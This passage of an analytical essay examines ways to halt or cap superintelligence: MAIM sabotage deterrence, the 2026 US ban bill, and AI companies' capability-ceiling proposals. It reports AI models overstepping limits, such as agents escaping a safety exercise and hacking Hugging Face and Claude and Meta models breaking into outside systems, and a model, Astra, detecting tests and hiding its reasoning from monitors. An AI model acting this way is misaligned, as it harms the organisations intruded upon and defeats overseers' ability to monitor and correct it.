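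The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, comes closer to a limit on building nuclear weapons. Five states kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today. In 2004 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make one.

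Many states that could build nuclear weapons have held back for decades, which is probably the best evidence in the nuclear record that technological development can stop at an intermediate stage and stay there. But many of them, including Germany and Japan, had American protection, and they could run reactors without owning bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A limit on superintelligence might not survive similar failures.

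Some states have used force to keep others from getting nuclear weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. Iraq responded by expanding a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered and dismantled only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have had a more lasting effect. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced its losses and later enriched far more uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Force usually delayed nuclear programmes, and in Iraq's case it may have made the government more determined.

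Nuclear peace also owed something to luck. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) mentions many occasions when an American or Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a fault. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts one officer talked the captain out of firing it. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one. The record is therefore compatible with an annual risk high enough that war would probably happen within a few centuries.

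### How mutual sabotage would work

The best-known proposal to apply deterrence to AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger them all. Either danger would give rivals good reason to sabotage an attempt to build one, and if every state expects sabotage, none gains by trying.

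They are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help and turn a small lead into an enormous one. Rivals could respond in steps:

1. Spies and hackers find out how far the project has got.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs.
3. The rival openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. It destroys data centres with missiles or other weapons.
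5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Moving up gradually gives the other government a chance to back down, and shows it that the threats are serious.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would be tempted to sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, and they propose measures to make this less dangerous. They say governments should explain which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and should build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to accept inspections, perhaps with the help of AI, so that no one attacks a data centre used only for services such as chatbots.

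Each country would also have to leave its own AI projects fairly easy to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a Cold War precedent. It limited the superpowers' missile defences so that both remained vulnerable to retaliation, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would attack before its rival had done anything violent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and complain that critics judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. For example, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a victim might not know who had attacked it. That matters little here, because a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur is. Wildeford and Delaney's objections about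 visibility, red lines and the effects of an attack are harder to answer.

### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres can lead a state to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a better training method, because satellites can photograph data centres but not algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

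False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a state secretly makes a bid for superintelligence in 2 per cent of years. Its rival's spies detect 90 per cent of these bids and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. Over a thousand years, they would raise about 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of all alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but whenever real bids are rare, even good spies will raise many false alarms.

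Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce it by encouraging inspections. They are right that countries would spy on each other in any case. But David Abecassis, who helped to write the draft treaty, points out in the MIRI essay that this reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but without inspectors nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. The reasoning is only partly circular, because lax security at AI companies already lets spies learn a good deal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also notes that states could deliberately increase both visibility and their ability to sabotage each other. However, they would have to want the stand-off to last, and a country that thought it was winning would not want that.

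### Where the red line would lie

AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is a single, distinct event. Critics call the resulting problem "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own measure. A foreign government that wanted to prevent fully automated research would have to decide whether to act at 50 per cent, 90 per cent or some other point, and would probably have to guess how much was already automated.

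Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems keen to test the threshold. This is a good reply, but the temptation to test a vague line would be much stronger with superintelligence, because a country might gain a great deal by getting a little closer to it, whereas it gains little by taking down another's power grid.

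The threat of sabotage also depends on how quickly automated research would produce superintelligence. If it took months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest, rivals would have time to notice and respond. If it took days or weeks, a state that crossed the red line would already be close to superintelligence. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Rivals could see these more easily, but they would have to treat an ordinary and profitable business as a reason for attack. States would also lose the benefits of the AI that those chips could have run.

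### Whether sabotage would delay a project for long

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If hackers corrupt the latest version, the developers can go back to an earlier one and lose only the work done since. If sabotage destroyed one month of progress every year, a project that would have taken ten years would take just under eleven. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, Abecassis has seen that the two sides often sabotage each other secretly and both keep advancing, but more slowly.

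Missiles could do more damage, but they might not do enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild data centres, put them underground, or spread a training run over many sites.

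Hendrycks and Khoja think this exaggerates how easily a project could escape. Today's leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A country that dispersed or hardened its computers would also spend time and money it could have used for research. This argument is convincing for the next few years, but it becomes weaker as better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs, a trend that would also weaken a treaty.

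A deeper objection, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, it might as well continue and risk sabotage. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor worse off even if the action succeeds. Sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial, so rivals would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry.

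Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would slow down to protect itself, and might choose less risky methods. If it ignored every warning and fortified its data centres, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what these steps would be, but a government that had already tried cyberattacks and sabotage would have few options left short of war.

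### Whether fear would cause a first strike

Under nuclear deterrence, a leader who is unsure what the other side is doing can usually afford to wait, because submarines at sea can still retaliate tomorrow. A leader who fears superintelligence may think that tomorrow will be too late. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to gain permanent dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* the harm of being dominated and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile when

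*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

If leaders think domination is ten times as bad as the consequences of attacking, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, they would attack once *p* passed 20 per cent. If they think domination is a hundred times as bad, they would attack once it passed 2 per cent. People who strongly believe superintelligence is important would therefore attack on very weak evidence, even though false alarms would be common. In Arnold's version, each side also knows that the other is making this calculation, which gives both a reason to strike first. Rehman and colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

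The leading country could try to calm its rivals by promising not to dominate them. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a review of this debate, considers a rule built into the American AI that would forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments. But the United States might not want to limit itself in this way, and once it was dominant nobody could hold it to an ordinary promise. Countries with weak AI industries are a further worry. China could hope to catch up, but Russia, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

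Attacking is also dangerous, which could prevent war or make the threat empty. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. MAIM works only if the threat of attack is believable enough to stop a superintelligence project but not so easy to trigger that a mistake starts a war. Governments would have to find that balance without any experience of doing so.

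Mazarr thinks leaders can avoid the problem because superintelligence will arrive unevenly, through many small steps, and no single step will let one country disarm another. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep roughly level in AI, and protect their infrastructure so well that a first strike would be pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War and favours making the AI industry more resilient without disrupting American progress.

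This would probably be safer than MAIM if Mazarr is right about gradual progress. But it would not help keep a civilisation short of superintelligence, because each country would be protecting the projects that its rivals might otherwise stop.

### How long a stand-off could last

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down if it does. Together these give a probability of about 25 per cent. He counts sabotage as effective if it causes a delay of at least six months, so the estimate is mostly of whether a stand-off would begin. He says that whether it would then last for years or decades depends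 on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

So far neither government seems to be thinking in these terms. Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. These views could change quickly if one country seemed about to fully automate its research.

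Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the stand-off would delay superintelligence for "some years", until states could move to a system with better verification. Extending it would be hard, because AI projects would have to stay visible to rivals and vulnerable to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. AI could hasten this by helping companies find and fix weaknesses in their software.

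States would also keep improving their AI right up to the red line. Stopping just short of a similar line has worked with nuclear technology. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs at the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms each, and has never built one. But if Japan did build a few bombs, it would still face nuclear powers with far larger arsenals. A country that built superintelligence might face no serious rival, so the situation would be much more tense with states just below that line.

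MAIM is therefore more plausible as a delay than as a way to keep a civilisation in an intermediate state. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and that a stand-off would give them the means and a motive to develop inspections. The draft treaty also relies on force as a last resort, after inspections, diplomacy and sanctions. Shared fear could help too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race and finds that cumulative risks, such as misuse or misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

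The Cold War offers some support for this path. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers had set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But they had first come close to nuclear war, and governments that relied on a similar crisis over AI would run the same risk.

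## A permanent ban in law: the US bill of 2026

A government that fears superintelligence can also stop its own companies by law, without waiting for a treaty or threatening a rival. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill combines a temporary freeze on the most advanced models with a permanent ban on superintelligence. The MIRI treaty would end once researchers knew how to control a superintelligence, but the bill sets no such condition for lifting its ban.

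Their case rests partly on recent accidents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to help them complete their assignment. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations without permission, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a testing mistake gave it internet access. These incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their models, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since none of the models was a superintelligence and better containment might have stopped them.

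### The freeze and the ban

Sanders and Casar's bill would make superintelligence illegal. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

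The first definition covers much more than the usual one, which requires a large lead over people at every cognitive task. A system slightly better than people in 60 per cent of domains and worse in the rest would be illegal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published when the sponsors announced their plan on 3 September, covered even more. It included any AI that could match people across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so, which would have banned AGI too.

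The freeze would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules for safety and model review. Companies could then resume, but would need permission to develop or distribute advanced models and approval before releasing them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

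| | Freeze | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | More than 10^25 operations in training | Ability beyond people's in most domains, or enough to disempower humanity |
| What officials have to find out | How much compute the training took | What the system can do |
| When it ends | When the department has its rules and reviews in place | Only if Congress changes the law |

The sponsors also want to deal with dangerous capabilities that fall short of superintelligence:

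- subverting commands to shut down
- carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks
- designing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons
- developing new AI in place of people

The department would watch for such capabilities throughout a model's life and supervise their removal. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

The last capability on the list, developing new AI, matters most for a singularity because Good's intelligence explosion depends on it. If the department could stop AI from doing so, it would block the usual route to superintelligence even while people disagreed about how to define the term. Casar stressed this on a press call, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

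People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. It could also have to dissolve and never do business again, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### What would happen to Claude

Anthropic's leading Claude model shows how both parts would apply. Anthropic does not publish the model's training compute, but GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, so a leading model of 2026 is almost certainly over the threshold. The freeze would stop Anthropic from training a successor of the same size. Customers could probably keep using the current model, since Tom's Guide notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots.

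The permanent ban is harder to apply. Nobody has shown that Claude could disempower humanity, so whether the ban covers Claude depends on whether it exceeds human performance in most domains. The case that it does is fairly strong if it is compared with an average adult, and much weaker if it is compared with the best specialist in each field. Under the definition of 3 September, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that Claude was legal, because it matches ordinary people at a broad range of tasks.

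The department might not need to decide whether Claude is a superintelligence. Claude models have already broken into outside systems, and they lead part of Anthropic's own AI research. Officials could order Anthropic to remove those capabilities either way. But a model that can find weaknesses in software can also help to repair them, and that benefit would be lost. Officials would also have to decide how much people must direct a research project for them, rather than the AI, to count as developing the next model.

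### Forbidding an ability nobody has seen

Congress would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, and the phrase "most domains" is vague. Suppose officials test a model in 100 domains, and it beats the average adult in 70 of them but a leading specialist in only 30. The model would be illegal if the law compared it with the average adult, but not if the law compared it with the specialist. The result would also depend on which domains were tested, because adding more kinds of physical or social work could make a banned model legal.

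The second definition is even harder to test. Officials can't let a system try to overthrow the government, so they would have to infer from narrower tests how dangerous it is, and two competent teams could easily disagree.

Another problem is that a company can't test a finished model until it has made it, and by then it may already have committed the crime and created the danger. The sponsors propose monitoring models at every stage, so that officials could interrupt training when dangerous capabilities first appeared. The standard of recklessness also helps, because prosecutors would have to prove only that somebody knowingly took a serious risk of breaking the law, not that they meant to build a superintelligence. If all this failed, the department would supervise the system's destruction, which would work only if the system could not resist and nobody had kept a copy.

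American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, so the department would need to turn these definitions into specific tests. Until it did, careful companies would stay well below the limit to avoid prison. The sponsors would probably welcome that, but it would also give an advantage to any company willing to interpret the law more loosely.

The narrower capabilities are therefore the most practical part of the definition. Officials can test today, without a theory of superintelligence, whether a model evades a shutdown command.

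### A number that stays put

The freeze avoids most of these arguments because officials can count operations before training begins. Its threshold is ten times the cap in the MIRI draft and equals the level at which Aguirre would start requiring reports. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach it, and one with 1,000 chips would take about 290 days. Inspectors in one cooperative country should be able to find projects of that size.

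But better methods would erode this number, as they would MIRI's cap. A short freeze could tolerate that, whereas a long one could not.

An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), set a threshold of 10^26 operations for its advanced AI testing programme, but allowed a cabinet secretary to propose a new definition by rule. That makes the definition easier to update as methods improve, but it also gives companies an official to lobby. Sanders and Casar instead rely on the new department's rules to replace the numerical threshold in their bill. The permanent ban would not weaken as methods improve, because it depends on what a system can do, not on how much computation was used to train it.

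The length of the freeze would depend on who ran the department. A president who disliked the freeze could appoint officials to write lenient rules quickly, and one who favoured it could let the rule-writing take years.

Chips would also pile up during a long freeze, but another bill that Sanders promoted would reduce this overhang. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, would stop new data centre construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. If both bills were in force, the country would have few new places to put the chips.

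### Stopping while others continue

Within the United States, a federal law largely answers Vinge's objection that somebody else would get there first. If every American company has to stop on the same day, none loses customers to another. This matters because their leaders say they are afraid to stop alone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

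The law would not apply to a company in Shanghai, and MIRI estimates that the United States would soon lose its lead if it froze development alone. Sanders and Casar reply that the United States should try to stop superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. But their summary does not make the American ban conditional on any of these.

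Acting first could help negotiations, because a government that had already stopped its own companies could ask others to do the same without seeming to seek an advantage. The American renunciation of biological weapons was followed by a treaty, although the United States could tolerate Soviet cheating only because germs were not decisive weapons. But an American freeze would also give China less reason to bargain, since China would already have the restraint it might otherwise have to make concessions to get.

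Export controls would slow a foreign project, but they cannot delay it indefinitely. So the freeze makes most sense as a way to gain a short time for negotiation. Without an agreement, a permanent American ban would probably just change which country built superintelligence, unless that country came to fear it as well.

### Who wants a ban

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Los Angeles Times quotes both in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

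A much wider group signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Bannon and Sanders disagree on most other issues, but both also oppose new data centres.

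The statement calls for a pause, though its conditions might take decades to meet. Someone who hopes for a safe superintelligence eventually could sign it and still have good reason to oppose a permanent ban. Counting its signatories therefore overstates the support for what Sanders and Casar propose.

Other campaigns seek treaties. Scientists and former politicians launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. Talks between the United States and China have so far produced nothing that broad. Campaigners in Washington have also turned to Congress. Sanders spoke on 15 September at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

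Opinion polls show that most Americans want limits on AI development, but not that most want a permanent ban. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults, published with its statement, 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who want a pause with people who want a permanent ban. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 per cent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, which is far short of supporting a freeze. Neither question mentioned China or prison sentences.

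Votes on data centres are even weaker evidence. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures in November restricted them, mostly because residents worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These voters might not object to a superintelligence built elsewhere.

### The administration's opposition

President Trump rejected the idea the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly, adding that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He had also ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Common Dreams concludes that he did not know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning. He may not have meant to endorse machines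 far beyond human ability, but he clearly opposed slowing AI down.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process through which developers can show models to the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. American officials also co-hosted the talks behind the G20 Carolina Principles, which all the G20 members endorsed in early September. Forkast reports that the principles advise countries to apply their existing rules for each industry and advise against creating AI regulators. The department proposed in the bill would be such a regulator.

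Amodei, Altman and Musk have all called for more government oversight, and OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed slowing development as the risks grow, but none of this amounts to giving up superintelligence permanently. Sanders's office complains that companies have promised to halt if their technology outran their safeguards but have done nothing meaningful to keep that promise.

### After the November elections

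The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree on much weaker rules. Democrats then won both chambers in November, according to Landes. Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if they did, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban after the result. Both the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were still in committee.

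Any bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. They would then need most Democrats to support an idea from the party's progressive wing, and usually 60 of the 100 senators to bring it to a vote. Trump could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. A permanent ban is therefore very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029, unless an accident much worse than those of 2026 persuades many Republicans to support one.

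Even if the bill passed, the ban would be permanent only in the sense that it had no end date. A later Congress and president could repeal it, perhaps after a few years in which nothing terrible had happened and China had pulled ahead.

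## A ceiling that rises with safety: the AI companies' proposals

Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence until Congress changed the law. On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic instead published proposals that would let developers build more capable models only as their safeguards improved. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a related idea, that developers might agree to keep annual growth in AI capability below a certain rate.

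### Why OpenAI would limit even a safe machine

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

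A company that could prove its system safe would satisfy the second principle but could still be blocked by the first. Altman and Brockman's reason for the first is that people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. If such a machine recommended rebuilding the world's banking system for reasons no economist could follow, people could still accept or refuse, but they would be guessing.

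The limit is a sensible precaution because nobody could confirm from the outside that a machine was perfectly aligned. A critic could reply that a perfectly aligned machine would want people to stay in control, and would hold back or explain itself, but people could mistake a flawed machine for an aligned one.

OpenAI's principle would let the limit rise with human ability, so every success in enhancing people would also allow smarter machines. Yet Vinge counted enhancing human brains as a route to the singularity.

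Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said society would have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman do not say who would decide for society.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on intelligence needs a way to measure it. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first "pretrain" a model to predict text, then train it in other ways to bring out particular skills. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen.

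Suppose the test text has two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(1/2) and −ln(1/4), which is 1.04. Its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.57 and a perplexity of about 1.8.

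Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its own computer code:

| Model | Log-perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

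Better training methods weaken a compute threshold, but a perplexity limit can account for them. If they make the model better at predicting text, its perplexity falls and the company still reaches the limit.

Pachocki admits four faults:

- Companies use different training data and different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Predicting text is not itself a task that anyone cares about.
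- The score misses improvements made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, a small fall in the score could mean a large jump in intelligence.

Suppose the floor is 0.60. The fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 closed about a fifth of the distance to it. Another fall of 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68, would close half of the remaining distance. Regulators who treated the two falls as equal would badly underestimate the second.

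Perplexity's most serious fault is probably that it does not measure later training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress, and it would encourage companies to put more effort into later training. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other tests.

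Pachocki gives no score for people either. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but it does not yet measure how far any of them is above human intelligence, which is what OpenAI's first principle would limit.

### Why monitoring comes first

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to be about monitoring, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Most other evidence of safety depends on monitoring. If a model behaves well only when it knows someone is watching, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later.

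Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning. This method became less reliable with Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under the new proposal, a company that got a result like that should stop at the threshold.

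Pachocki's example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He thinks developers may need it soon. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when one of them suddenly began solving many. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would probably progress too slowly to keep up.

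### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress as well as the level it reaches. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to extend the coordination to the rest of the world, including China.

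His second essay, on 30 November, proposed five rules for Congress to make into law, as Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports:

- Companies would assess the risks before training or using a powerful model.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
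- A new leading model could not help to build a more capable one for 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or release increasingly capable models without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is aimed at Good's intelligence explosion. Even if AI could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But it limits how many generations there are, not how much each one improves. It would also apply only to "significantly" more capable models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades.

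Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. The wait is far too short to restrain a fast intelligence explosion, but the trial could show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research. Safety and security work is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

The company also delayed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It moved more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and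 a quarter of such a lead over China.

### What happened when OpenAI stopped alone

OpenAI had already acted alone in September, when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got access to a public chatbot during a training task.

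OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though it gives no figure, and complains that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Its rivals carried on, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November.

So a leading company can stop by itself, at least briefly and after something has gone wrong. That is more than one would expect from Vinge's argument, but OpenAI was repairing known weaknesses, which a company has commercial reasons to do anyway. Holding back a model that seemed to work well would be much harder. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

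Anthropic's delay is even weaker evidence, because outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work that was put off. Tech Trenches believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, although some of the demand came from funds that had to buy the stock because it was joining an index.

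### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

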